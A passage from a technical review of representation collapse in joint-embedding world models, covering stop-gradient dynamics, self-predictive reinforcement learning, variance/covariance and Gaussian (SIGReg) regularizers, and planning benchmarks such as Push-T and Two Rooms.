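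A slow target network helps satisfy the condition early in training, when the predictor is still small. On STL-10, a collection of small photographs, BYOL with a symmetric linear predictor reached 75.09% accuracy with the moving average and 36.62% without it. An unconstrained linear predictor still reached 72.85% without the moving average, so the symmetric theory does not fully explain these results. However, Tian and colleagues observed the alignment when they trained a deep residual network with an unconstrained predictor. The same run showed dimensional collapse in progress, as some eigenvalues of F grew while others shrank towards zero.

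For a single direction, let w be the encoder's gain and p the predictor's. If both networks learn at the same rate and the target is the current encoder, as in SimSiam, then

dw/dt = w [ p − (1+s)p² − h ] and dp/dt = w² [ 1 − (1+s)p ] − hp.

In the equation for w, the term p is the pull towards the target, which makes the gain grow. The term (1+s)p² penalizes large predictions, and noise increases this penalty. h is weight decay.

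Without the stop-gradient, the first equation becomes

dw/dt = −w [ s(1 + p²) + (1 − p)² + h ].

No term in these brackets can be negative, so the gain can only shrink. If training can also move the target, shortening both embeddings always reduces their squared difference.

### The survival threshold

The two equations with the stop-gradient simplify further. They imply that w² − p² decays as exp(−2ht), so weight decay gradually makes the two gains equal. Setting w = p gives

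dp/dt = −p [ (1+s)p² − p + h ].

The gain stops changing at p = 0 or where (1+s)p² − p + h = 0. With s = 1 and h = 0.08, this equation becomes 2p² − p + 0.08 = 0, which has solutions 0.1 and 0.4. Below 0.1 the left side is positive, so the gain decays to zero and the direction is lost. Between 0.1 and 0.4 the left side is negative, so the gain grows to 0.4. A difference in starting gain as small as 0.09 versus 0.11 therefore determines whether the learner keeps the direction.

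Non-zero solutions exist only if h ≤ 1/(4(1+s)). More noise raises the starting gain a direction needs and lowers the gain it eventually reaches, as these values for h = 0.08 show.

| Noise s | Gain below which a direction dies | Final gain of a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| 3 | every direction dies | – |

At s = 3 the limit on h is 0.0625, so a weight decay of 0.08 is too strong for any starting value.

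A lagging target makes it harder for a direction to survive. If the target's gain is a fraction τ of the online network's, the limit becomes h ≤ τ²/(4(1+s)). For s = 1 and h = 0.08, a direction can survive only while τ is at least 0.8. τ rises towards 1 as the encoder settles, but some directions may be lost before then. So although the moving average helps the eigenvectors align, it can also trap weak directions near zero.

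Weight decay removes any initial difference between w and p. Without it, any positive start with w = p still avoids collapse, but if w and p start out different, the difference never disappears, and the encoder's final gain depends partly on chance. On STL-10, accuracy was 74.51% with weight decay and 70.62% without it.

In this model every direction has the same variance and noise, so whether a direction survives depends only on its starting gain. The directions a user will later need for goals are no more likely to survive than the others.

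Tian and colleagues also tested DirectPred, which computes the predictor from F instead of training it. It sets each p to the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue of F, plus a small boost that matters most for weak directions. On STL-10, a moderate boost raised accuracy from 76.77% to 77.86%, and a larger one lowered it to 75.06%. When they instead subtracted a constant from the eigenvalues, which sets p to zero for the weakest directions, performance became very poor, they think because many directions fell below the threshold. With the largest constant they tried, training the predictor by gradient descent on every other step brought accuracy back to 75.01%. These results fit the theory, but classification accuracy doesn't show which directions came back.

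### Noise that differs between directions

Real alterations don't disturb every direction equally. The following calculation extends the model of Tian and colleagues beyond their assumption of equal noise, and it assumes that each direction still evolves alone. If a direction has data variance a and noise variance c, the fixed points solve

(a+c)p² − ap + h = 0,

and the direction can survive only if a × a/(a+c) ≥ 4h. Here a/(a+c) is the shared fraction from the contrastive analysis. With a = 1 and h = 0.08, directions with s = 1 and s = 3 can now sit side by side in one encoder. The quieter one reaches a gain of 0.4 if it starts above 0.1, and the noisier one always dies.

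The value 0.08 keeps the arithmetic simple but is high. Tian and colleagues' STL-10 experiments used a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0004, which gives h ≈ 0.013. At that value, a direction with unit variance survives until its noise is almost 18 times its variance. Low variance is then the greater danger, because even a noise-free direction needs a variance of at least 0.053 to survive. A small object changes few pixels, so its variance could fall below that. Practical systems also scale embeddings to length 1, which this model leaves out, so the exact limits don't apply to them.

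For two frames of one trajectory, the shared fraction is again the correlation ρ. With unit variance, the fixed points solve p² − ρp + h = 0, so the learner can keep a direction only if ρ ≥ 2√h. At h = 0.08 this threshold is 0.57, which the drawer and the wrist from the discussion of contrastive learners both easily meet when the paired frames are consecutive. At a gap of 50 frames, the drawer's correlation is 0.61, so the learner can still keep it, but the wrist's is 0.005, so the learner loses it. Reducing h to 0.013 lowers the threshold only to 0.23, which is still far above the wrist's correlation.

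A published treatment of differences between directions comes from De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, who study a linear JEPA that predicts the embedding of a whole input from a partly masked one. Near complete collapse, each direction has a ratio μ of the force that makes it grow to the force that shrinks it. If the target's own coordinates are not masked, μ works out as

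μ = (share of the variation retained between views) / (predictor's gain).

A direction grows from zero when μ exceeds 1, and the number of such directions limits the rank that can emerge. Suppose the predictor starts with a gain of 0.4 in every direction. A direction with a retained share of 0.5 then has μ = 1.25 and grows, while one with a share of 0.25 has μ = 0.63 and stays at zero. If the predictor starts at 0.2 instead, both directions grow.

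This suggests starting with a weak predictor, whereas the survival threshold implies that a direction is lost if the predictor starts too weak. The results differ because De Melo Costa and colleagues leave weight decay out of their equations. With s = 1 and h = 0.08, the encoder's gain grows only while the predictor's gain is between 0.1 and 0.4. *Drive vs. Decay* explains the upper limit, and weight decay adds the lower one.

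De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary in more than 800 configurations of a simple JEPA trained on tabular data. Their analysis treats the predictor as fixed because they prove that it barely changes while the encoder is close to zero. The theory covers early training, and the experiments use tables and images, not control tasks.

### Predicting the next state

An agent's encoder can learn from experience by predicting the embedding of the next state. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for a finite set of states. The embeddings form a matrix Φ with one row for each state and k columns. A k × k matrix P predicts the embedding of the next state y from that of the current state x, and training minimizes

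E ‖ Pᵀφ(x) − stopgrad(φ(y)) ‖².

A constant embedding also minimizes this loss. Tang and colleagues prove that training can't reach it from a non-collapsed start, because ΦᵀΦ never changes, if the predictor is always optimal for the current embedding, the target has a stop-gradient, and the updates are infinitely small.

The proof uses the fact that an optimal least-squares predictor leaves an error uncorrelated with its input, φ(x). The update to Φ is built from this error, so it is always orthogonal to the existing columns of Φ. The columns can therefore rotate, but they can't shrink or turn towards one another.

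Tang and colleagues simulated 100 random environments with two-column embeddings. When they let gradients flow into the target or added noise to the optimal predictor, the columns began to line up. They also observed partial collapse at finite learning rates, which the theorem doesn't cover, even with an optimal predictor and the stop-gradient in place.

The theorem also implies that a direction that starts weak stays weak. Tian and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their equations. If the predictor learns α times faster than the encoder and there is no weight decay, w² grows 1/α as much as p², so a very fast predictor leaves the encoder almost unchanged. An optimal predictor prevents collapse in theory, but it can also prevent useful growth. When they replaced BYOL's trained linear predictor with an estimate of the optimal one, accuracy on STL-10 was at most 41%, compared with 74–75%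 before.

### Which functions of the state remain

A constant ΦᵀΦ guarantees k directions in the embedding but doesn't determine what they encode. For that, Tang and colleagues turn to the transition matrix T, whose entry for states x and y is the probability of moving from x to y under the agent's policy. An eigenvector u of T assigns a number to every state, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which that number shrinks, on average, in one step:

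E[u(y) | x] = λu(x).

Slowly changing features have eigenvalues close to 1. A feature that one step completely randomizes has an eigenvalue of 0.

Suppose that T is symmetric (moving from x to y is as likely as moving from y to x), that all states are equally common in the data, and that the columns of Φ start out orthonormal. Then training never decreases the objective

f(Φ) = Trace[ (ΦᵀTΦ)ᵀ(ΦᵀTΦ) ].

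If the columns are eigenvectors of T, f is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. It is largest when the columns span the same space as the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The embedding therefore moves towards features that are easy to predict from one step to the next.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the maximum. In a two-state example where the agent stays put with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. A one-dimensional embedding that starts near the second eigenvector has f ≈ 0.64, and every small rotation away from that eigenvector lowers f, so training settles there and never reaches the maximum at the first eigenvector. Tang and colleagues describe such a run as ending at one of four other stationary points, which contradicts their own theorem, because f is zero at those points and the theorem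 implies that f never decreases during training.

The theorem also doesn't cover asymmetric transitions, which are common in robotics (a robot can easily push a block off a table but may be unable to lift it back). With asymmetric transitions, f can fall during training. In random asymmetric environments, it usually rose well above its starting value but didn't always reach the maximum. Tang and colleagues also built a three-state example in which f barely changed. They propose training two embeddings, one to predict forwards in time and the other backwards, which requires weaker assumptions about T.

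### Two lanes that become one

A random walk moves through a corridor 20 cells long and 2 cells wide. At each step, it picks the long or the short axis with equal probability, then picks one of the two directions along that axis. The walk stays put if a wall is in the way. The transition matrix is symmetric, so the theorem about f applies.

Each eigenvector combines a wave along the corridor with a pattern across it, and its eigenvalue is the average of the two parts' eigenvalues. Waves along the corridor have eigenvalues cos(πk/20) for k = 0 to 19. Across the corridor, the pattern that is equal in both lanes has eigenvalue 1. The pattern with opposite signs has eigenvalue 0, because one step across the corridor leaves the walk equally likely to be in either lane.

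| Feature | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Slowest wave along the corridor (k = 1) | 0.994 |
| Tenth feature (k = 9) | 0.578 |
| Lane alone | 0.5 |
| Next wave along the corridor (k = 10) | 0.5 |

Features that ignore the lane have eigenvalues (1 + cos(πk/20))/2, which exceed 0.5 for k = 0 to 9. No other feature has an absolute eigenvalue above 0.5, so these ten rank above any feature that distinguishes the lanes. An embedding that keeps only the top ten therefore gives the same code to both cells at each position along the corridor. If the user asks for cell 15 in the left lane and the agent stops at cell 15 in the right lane, the latent cost is zero.

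The embedding encodes position along the corridor in nine dimensions but doesn't encode the lane, and the spectrum shows almost no sign of this loss. The ten columns are orthonormal, and centring the embeddings removes only the constant column. The other nine have equal singular values, so the effective rank is 9 out of a possible 10.

An eleventh dimension might not capture the lane, because the lane is tied with another wave. Twelve dimensions are enough to keep both. Longer corridors need more dimensions. In a corridor 200 cells long, a hundred features would come before the lane.

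The data-collection policy matters as much as the size of the embedding. If the walk picks the short axis only 10% of the time, the lane's eigenvalue rises to 0.9 and only four features come before it, so the lane changes slowly enough for the embedding to keep it. Contrastive learners trained on paired frames also favour slow variables, but here the fixed number of dimensions adds a hard cut-off.

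Training might still miss the top ten features. Nine of the corridor's 40 eigenvalues are negative, and all nine belong to features that differ between the lanes. As in the two-state example, an embedding that starts close to one of these features can get stuck there. It would then distinguish the lanes but lose some information about position.

### When the predictor knows the action

World models for planning also receive the agent's action, which changes the order of the features. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate linear predictor for each action and extend the analysis to this case. They assume a uniform choice of actions and symmetric transition matrices that all have the same eigenvectors. Let λ_a be a feature's eigenvalue under action a. Without the action, the objective ranks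 features by the square of the mean eigenvalue. With the action, it ranks them by the mean of the squares, and

mean of λ_a² = (mean of λ_a)² + variance of λ_a.

The variance term favours features that different actions affect differently.

The corridor can satisfy all these assumptions. If the agent has two actions, a random step along the corridor and a random step across it, their average is the random walk above. The agent could instead have three actions: a random step along the corridor, a guaranteed switch to the other lane, and waiting. The lane's eigenvalue is then 1 for the step along the corridor, −1 for the switch, and 1 for waiting.

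| Actions | Lane's score without the action | Features above it | Lane's score with the action | Features above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step along, random step across | 0.25 | 10 | 0.5 | 19 |
| Random step along, switch lanes, wait | 0.11 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

When an action switches lanes reliably, conditioning on it moves the lane from behind twenty features to a tie with the constant for first place. Conditioning lowers the lane's rank if the step across is random, because the step destroys information about the lane even when the predictor knows that the step happened. Fast waves along the corridor also become easier to predict. Conditioning on actions therefore protects a variable when the action determines what happens to it.

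Khetarpal and colleagues found that action-conditioned prediction worked better overall with two reinforcement-learning algorithms on small grid worlds and classic control problems. They call the original assumptions about initialization, state distribution and symmetry "quite strong and impractical". Real actions, such as moving left, rarely have symmetric transitions.

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) extends the prediction to longer horizons. Its predictor receives an action and a policy, and outputs a discounted sum of the embeddings of the states that the policy will visit. Looking further ahead keeps the corridor's top ten features in the same order but widens the gaps between their eigenvalues. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slowest wave's eigenvalue goes from about twice the lane's to about ten times. Conditioning on policies could offset this if some policies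 keep to one lane.

TD-JEPA also uses an embedding to define its tasks, and each reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If the embedding maps both lanes to the same point, no choice of weights can reward one lane over the other. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealized version, with linear predictors that don't take actions as input, doesn't collapse if it is initialized suitably. Their actual algorithm still adds a penalty that keeps the coordinates close to orthonormal.

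Standard variance and covariance regularizers subtract the mean embedding, which removes the constant feature at the top of the list. *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this feature carries global information about the dynamics. Its uncentred penalty improved the scores of TD7, an algorithm that predicts embeddings from states and actions, by about 22% when TD7 made 20 training updates per environment step. That is a reason to keep the feature when estimating future reward. However, the feature cancels out of the straight-line distance between φ(s) and φ(g) because it adds the same amount to both, so for reaching goals it uses up a dimension that could have encoded the lane.

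All of this assumes that the predictor uses the action. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that the predictor can match the target while ignoring its action input if the target encoder is given a trajectory that already contains the action's effect. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) adds that constraints against collapse can keep the embedding spread out without forcing it to represent how actions change the state.

A low prediction error is also poor evidence that the embedding has kept its directions. *JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a robot policy to predict both actions and future embeddings. With the action loss removed, the embedding collapsed to a 24-dimensional subspace, yet the predictor picked out the correct future embedding 97.6% of the time, up from 52.5% in the normal run. This is probably because the future becomes nearly deterministic once the embedding has dropped whatever is hard to predict.

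## The case that spreading the embedding restores lost goals

An agent cannot distinguish between two goals that have the same embedding, so the most direct way to restore lost directions is to add a penalty that grows when the embedding varies too little along any direction. This approach is appealing because the designer doesn't have to guess which goals a user will ask for.

The gripper and drawer show the argument at its best. There, an error of almost 2 units in the drawer could pass a threshold of 0.1. Suppose training instead forces the embeddings to have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, which makes their covariance matrix the identity. For an invertible linear encoder W and states with covariance Σ, this means WΣWᵀ = I. The squared latent distance for an error e is then

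‖We‖² = eᵀΣ⁻¹e.

If the gripper and the drawer vary independently with variance 1, Σ is the identity matrix and latent distance equals true distance. The largest undetected error then drops from 2 units to 0.1.

The formula also shows that the guarantee depends on the training data. If the drawer's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 in that data, equalizing the variances multiplies the position by 10. This helps a user who cares about the drawer, but amplifying a quantity that rarely changes can mislead a planner when that quantity is irrelevant.

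### Variance and covariance penalties

VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun published in 2022, splits the requirement into two penalties. For a batch of embeddings with D coordinates, the variance penalty is

L_var = (1/D) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε)),

where zⱼ is the j-th coordinate, γ is the target standard deviation (usually 1) and ε is a tiny constant. The covariance penalty is

L_cov = (1/D) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²,

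where C is the batch's covariance matrix. VICReg also pulls partners together, but in a world model the prediction loss takes over that job.

The square root in L_var keeps the penalty from fading for the weakest coordinates. If a coordinate is w times an input of variance 1, its standard deviation is |w|, so the penalty pushes w up about equally hard at 0.05 and at 0.5. A penalty on the variance itself would have slope 2w, which is small when w is small. In the model of Tian and colleagues, with noise s = 1 and weight decay h = 0.08, a direction whose two gains start at 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.00175 and collapses. Adding L_var with a weight of 0.01 makes the encoder's gain grow at about 0.008 instead, which prevents the collapse.

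However, the variance penalty enforces its floor only if the designer sets its weight high enough, so a variable that is hard to predict can still end up with a low gain. Without a stop-gradient, the prediction loss in that model always shrinks the encoder's gain, and with the best predictor and no weight decay, the rate is w(s + s/(1+s)). A penalty with weight α can therefore hold a coordinate at standard deviation 1 only if α is at least s + s/(1+s), which is 1.5 for s = 1 and 4.8 for s = 4. With α = 1.5, the coordinate with less noise reaches a standard deviation of 1, while the noisier one stops at 0.31.

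Each penalty also needs the other. Let x have variance 1, and let the encoder output z = (x, x). Both coordinates have the required variance, so the variance penalty is zero, but all the embeddings lie on one line and the rank is one. The two off-diagonal entries of C are both 1, so the covariance penalty is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. The covariance penalty alone would also allow collapse, since a constant embedding has zero covariances and therefore zero penalty.

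Even together, they set a minimum for the variance but no maximum. The embedding z = (20x, y), where x and y are independent and each have variance 1, incurs neither penalty. Its strongest gain is 20 times its weakest, as in the drawer example. In practice the prediction loss discourages this, because prediction errors grow with the scale of the embedding.

Barlow Twins, published by Zbontar, Jing and colleagues in 2021, combines the two requirements in one matrix. Let Rᵢⱼ be the correlation between coordinate i of one view's embedding and coordinate j of its partner's. The loss is

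L = Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Rᵢⱼ².

The first sum penalises disagreement between paired frames, and the second penalises redundancy between coordinates. Correlations don't depend on scale, so shrinking the whole embedding a thousandfold changes neither sum. The first sum is also smaller when coordinates encode stable variables, because a coordinate encoding a variable with correlation ρ between paired frames contributes (1 − ρ)², whatever its gain.

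### One variable that fills two dimensions

Zero correlation does not mean independence. Let x be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let y be an independent state variable, and let the encoder output

z = (x, (x² − 1)/√2).

The second coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Its covariance with x is E[x³ − x]/√2, which is also 0. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, both VICReg penalties are 0, and the effective rank is 2 out of 2, but the embedding doesn't encode y. Goals with x = 1 and y = 0 have the same embedding as goals with x = 1 and y = 5, so no threshold on latent distance can separate them.

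The embeddings lie on a parabola. A parabola extends in two directions, and the covariance matrix measures only that extent, but a single number specifies any point on the curve. The matrix of the encoder's derivatives with respect to x and y has rank 1 at every state, so the local test from the drawer example does reveal the loss.

The trick extends to any number of dimensions. The next coordinate could be (x³ − 3x)/√6, which also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other two. Similar coordinates can arise without being designed. Self-predictive learning favours nine waves along the corridor, and after rescaling, these incur no variance or covariance penalty but still give both lanes the same code.

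### Testing every projection for normality

SIGReg, from *LeJEPA* (2025) by Balestriero and LeCun, pushes embeddings toward a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance I. This is a stronger constraint than an even covariance matrix, because the Gaussian's coordinates are independent and none of them can be a function of another.

Testing a distribution in hundreds of dimensions directly is hard, so SIGReg tests one-dimensional shadows of it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give the steps. Draw M random directions u of length 1 and project every embedding onto each, so that hₙ = u·zₙ. For each direction, compute the empirical characteristic function, an average of complex exponentials whose values at all t identify the distribution:

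φ_N(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t hₙ).

For a standard Gaussian the corresponding function is exp(−t²/2). The Epps–Pulley statistic adds up the squared gap, with a weight ω(t) that favours small t:

T = ∫ ω(t) |φ_N(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt.

SIGReg is the average of T over the M directions. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies testing one-dimensional projections instead of the full distribution, because two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections match.

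Both problem embeddings fail this test. For z = (x, x), the projection onto (1, −1)/√2 is always 0, so φ_N(1) is 1. The Gaussian value is 0.61, which gives a squared gap of 0.155. On the parabola, the second coordinate never falls below −0.71, whereas a standard Gaussian does 24% of the time. The coordinate's characteristic function at t = 1 is about 0.74 − 0.17i, which gives a squared gap of 0.05.

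An exact match to the Gaussian would even give something close to a proof that no variable has gone missing. Suppose the encoder is smooth and has as many output coordinates as the state has variables. Write p(s) for the density of the training data at state s, and J(s) for the matrix of the encoder's derivatives there. By the change-of-variables rule, the density of the embeddings at φ(s) is at least p(s)/|det J(s)|. A standard Gaussian is nowhere denser than (2π)^(−D/2), so

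|det J(s)| ≥ (2π)^(D/2) p(s).

The determinant is the product of the local gains. It is positive wherever the data have positive density, so no gain there is zero and every small difference between goals changes the embedding. This argument is stronger than one about covariance because it concerns how the encoder maps states, while covariance describes only the shape of the resulting cloud of embeddings.

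The argument has two weak points. The first is that the bound applies to the product of the gains, so one gain can be tiny if another is large. For example, suppose the state is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the encoder rotates each state about the origin by 20 radians per unit of distance from the origin. The embeddings are still exactly Gaussian, but one unit from the origin the local gains are about 20 and 0.05.

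The number of dimensions is also a problem. The state variables here are everything that varies in the images, including lighting and background. If the embedding has fewer coordinates than there are state variables, the encoder has to drop or merge some of them, and the Gaussian target does not favor dropping the lighting over dropping the drawer. If it has more, a smooth encoder cannot match the target, because its outputs cannot fill the space. Two variables, for example, can trace out only a surface.

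### How strongly the penalties act on missing directions

An exact match is an ideal, so the size of the penalty for an approximate match also matters. The table gives the covariance penalty and SIGReg's average squared gap at t = 1 for a large batch of embeddings with 192 dimensions, the size LeWorldModel uses. The embeddings are assumed to be Gaussian within a randomly oriented subspace of k dimensions, with variance 192/k along each so that the total variance is the same for every k.

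| Directions in use | Covariance penalty | SIGReg's gap at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete collapse) | 0 (but the variance penalty is 1) | 0.155 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.016 |
| 96 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 192 | 0 | 0 |

SIGReg penalizes an embedding that has lost half its directions less than 1% as much as one that has collapsed completely. A random direction in 192 dimensions mixes all the embedding's directions, so each projection still has a variance near 1 and looks nearly Gaussian. The Gaussian target excludes more bad embeddings in principle, but the random projections that make it practical to compute do little to keep the last few dozen directions from collapsing. Contrastive learners had a similar weakness.

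The penalty weight therefore needs tuning, even though it is SIGReg's only important setting. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) trained image encoders on CIFAR-10 and classified the images with a linear readout. SIGReg reached 90.88% accuracy with a weight of 10 and 27.20% with a weight of 0.1. VICReg reached 90.12% at its best setting and 10.00%, which is chance, at its worst. SIGReg averaged 89.22% over the settings they tried and VICReg averaged 84.90%, so SIGReg seems easier to tune. These results measure classification accuracy, so they are weak evidence about whether the distances suit a planner.

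### Navigation with variance and covariance penalties

For control, other terms in the loss may also matter. The world model that Sobal and colleagues trained, PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), combines prediction with VICReg's two penalties and three more terms. One keeps each coordinate varying within a single trajectory, so that the embedding cannot get all its variance from differences between trajectories. Another keeps consecutive embeddings close together. The third is an inverse-dynamics loss, which penalizes the model when a small network cannot recover the action from two consecutive embeddings. Sobal and colleagues give this loss a positive weight in every setting they list, between 0.5 and 5.4.

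In the Two-Rooms environment, a dot has to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal on the other side. The wall and the door never move. With 3 million transitions of good data, PLDM reached 79.6% of its goals, the lowest score of six methods. The other five learn policies instead of planning, and scored between 86.0% and 100%. When no training trajectory passed through the door, PLDM fell to 34.4%, but four of the others fell further, to between 8.4% and 26.3%.

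The exception was HILP, which trains its embedding so that distance reflects the number of steps between two states. It reached 100% in both conditions. So in this fixed scene, training the distance directly worked better than a combination of techniques centered on spreading the embedding.

PLDM did best when the maze layout changed. Sobal and colleagues trained all the methods on random mazes and tested them on new layouts. PLDM generalized from as few as five training mazes, while the others failed. On a single fixed maze, all six methods had succeeded at least 97% of the time. The comparison favours learning a predictor and planning with it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the embedding, because PLDM's loss includes inverse dynamics throughout.

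Terver and colleagues ablated a similar model term by term. They used a 32-dimensional embedding and a version of Two Rooms in which the wall moves between episodes. The planning cost was the sum of latent distances along the predicted path. Each result is averaged over three training runs, with three checkpoints per run and 20 episodes per checkpoint.

| Term removed | Inverse dynamics present | Success (%) |
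|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 97 |
| Variance | yes | 47 |
| Covariance | yes | 46 |
| Smoothness over time | yes | 61 |
| Inverse dynamics | no | 1 |

Removing either spread penalty lowers the success rate by about 50 percentage points, which is the best direct evidence in these studies that spread helps an agent reach goals. The two drops probably have different causes. Without the variance penalty, the prediction, covariance and smoothness terms all improve as the embedding shrinks, and only the inverse dynamics term opposes complete collapse. Without the covariance penalty, coordinates can duplicate each other, as in z = (x, x). Terver and colleagues report no spectra for these runs, so this explanation is a guess.

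The last row is a serious problem for any claim that spread is sufficient, because both spread penalties were active in that run and the agent almost never reached its goal. A wall that stays put within an episode but moves between episodes can provide variance without making prediction harder, so the embedding can satisfy the penalties by encoding the wall instead of the agent. Spread helped the agent a great deal when inverse dynamics was present, but hardly at all without it. These results don't show how well inverse dynamics would work with neither penalty, because each run removed only one term.

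### Prediction and SIGReg alone

LeWorldModel is a better test of whether spreading the embedding restores lost goals, because its loss has only two terms, prediction and SIGReg, and it uses neither inverse dynamics nor a stop-gradient. Its planner also measures distance in the space that SIGReg regularizes, whereas SimCLR's loss acts on the output of a projector that users discard after training.

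Maes and colleagues trained on 20,000 expert episodes of Push-T and tested on 50 trajectories. Each goal was a state 25 steps later in the same recorded trajectory, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. LeWorldModel succeeded 96.0% of the time, averaged over three training runs. Their version of PLDM reached 78.0%, and DINO-WM reached 92.0%. DINO-WM trains only a predictor on top of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images.

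Maes and colleagues searched 256 combinations of loss weights for PLDM on Push-T, and the best one they report gives inverse dynamics a weight of zero. Their PLDM therefore uses variance and covariance penalties and some terms over time, so the comparison with PLDM is between two ways of spreading an embedding without inverse dynamics. Both work reasonably well on Push-T. Fu and colleagues trained a model on the same task without any anti-collapse penalty, and a linear readout could recover nothing from its embedding. Spreading an embedding can therefore be enough by itself to make a useless one useful.

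It is less clear that the Gaussian target explains the 18-point lead over PLDM. The lead shrinks to 4 points (84% against 80%) when the planner uses Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, instead of sampling action sequences. LeWorldModel also falls to 78% when its predictor is trained without dropout, a regularization method that randomly switches off units during training. Choices unrelated to spread can evidently change the score by as much as the gap between the two models.

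Readouts from the embeddings give some support to the Gaussian target. The block's angle is the hardest part of a Push-T goal to read. A linear readout of it had a correlation of 0.902 with the true angle for LeWorldModel and 0.745 for PLDM, and a nonlinear readout had correlations of 0.990 and 0.972. Both embeddings therefore contain the angle, but LeWorldModel's encodes it more linearly, which may make distances easier to plan with.

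Results in the other three environments were mixed. LeWorldModel outperformed both rivals on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to match a target pose, but did slightly worse than DINO-WM on Cube. On Two-Room, the simplest of the four environments, it did worse than both. Maes and colleagues suggest that the Two-Room data vary in too few ways to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. This fits the dimension-counting argument, because the only thing that moves in Two-Room is a dot with two coordinates.

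A linear readout nevertheless recovered the dot's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, with a correlation of 0.996 for both. Both embeddings therefore contain the position, so the problem must lie in the distances, the predictor or the search. The parabola shows how the distances could be misleading. For a goal at x = 1, the state x = −1 has a latent distance of 2.0 and the state x = 2 a distance of 2.3, so x = −1 scores better even though it is farther from the goal. Bending two variables through 192 dimensions may create many such errors, although Maes and colleagues did not test for this.

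The Cube readouts cast more doubt on the claim that spreading the embedding restores lost goals. The table gives the correlation between the true value and a nonlinear readout.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Gripper opening | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Gripper's rotation | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.917 |
| Cube's rotation | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.304 |

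The gripper's rotation is visible in the images, since DINO-WM's frozen encoder captures it, but both models with spread penalties lose most of it. If a user specified a particular rotation as the goal, the latent cost would probably hardly depend on it. The comparison favors DINO-WM, however, because it keeps about 200 times as many tokens (vectors for separate patches of the image) as LeWorldModel. All three models do poorly on the cube's rotation, so that row is weaker evidence against spread. Planning success doesn't reveal either loss, because the Cube task specifies only the cube's position.

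### Fixed and changing scenes

Across these experiments, the presence of inverse dynamics is mixed up with whether the scene changes.

| Test | Scene | Inverse dynamics | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues, Two-Rooms | fixed | yes | 79.6 |
| Maes and colleagues, Push-T, SIGReg | fixed | no | 96.0 |
| Maes and colleagues, Push-T, PLDM | fixed | no | 78.0 |
| Terver and colleagues, Two Rooms | wall moves between episodes | yes | 97 |
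| Terver and colleagues, Two Rooms | wall moves between episodes | no | 1 |

Spreading the embedding without inverse dynamics succeeds in the fixed scenes and fails in the one that changes. The tests differ in their tasks, encoders and planners, so the table can't establish the cause. Comparing two similar models without inverse dynamics gives better evidence. The PLDM variant beat LeWorldModel on Two-Room, in what appears to be a fixed layout, while Terver and colleagues' model reached 1% when the wall moved. But PLDM also penalizes low variance within a trajectory, which could account for some of the difference.

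A fixed scene is a favourable test for spreading the embedding. If the camera, table and lighting never change, nearly all the variation in the images comes from things the agent can move, so an embedding penalised for low variance has little else to encode. In Push-T, the state is five numbers (the positions of the robot and block, and the block's angle), and all five matter for the goal or for reaching it. In a home or warehouse, the furniture, daylight and shelf contents would differ between recordings. SIGReg in LeWorldModel compares embeddings across the batch separately at each time step, so these differences would count towards the required spread just as much as a drawer's position.

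Even in a fixed scene, LeWorldModel seems to learn static content first. Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn its embeddings back into images. Early in training, the images showed slowly changing features, and the moving parts became clear later. With only one scene, the model can finish learning the static content and then learn what moves. The fixed-scene results don't show whether it would do so with thousands of different backgrounds and a limited number of dimensions.

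Freezing a pretrained encoder avoids the need for a spread penalty, because training the predictor cannot collapse an encoder that doesn't change. But freezing also prevents training from adding a direction that the encoder lacks, so the designer can only choose among the sets of directions that existing encoders provide. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several frozen encoders and found that the best choice depended on the task. A small DINOv2 model worked best for simulated navigation, and a large DINOv3 model worked best for manipulation with real robots.

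## The case that spread can preserve the wrong content

Variance and covariance penalties and SIGReg measure how much embeddings differ from one another, but not what makes them differ. Differences between the recorded scenes can satisfy these penalties even if the embedding leaves out the position of the robot's arm. This failure, called slow-feature collapse, may explain why Terver and colleagues' model succeeded 1% of the time without inverse dynamics.

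### An encoder that copies the background

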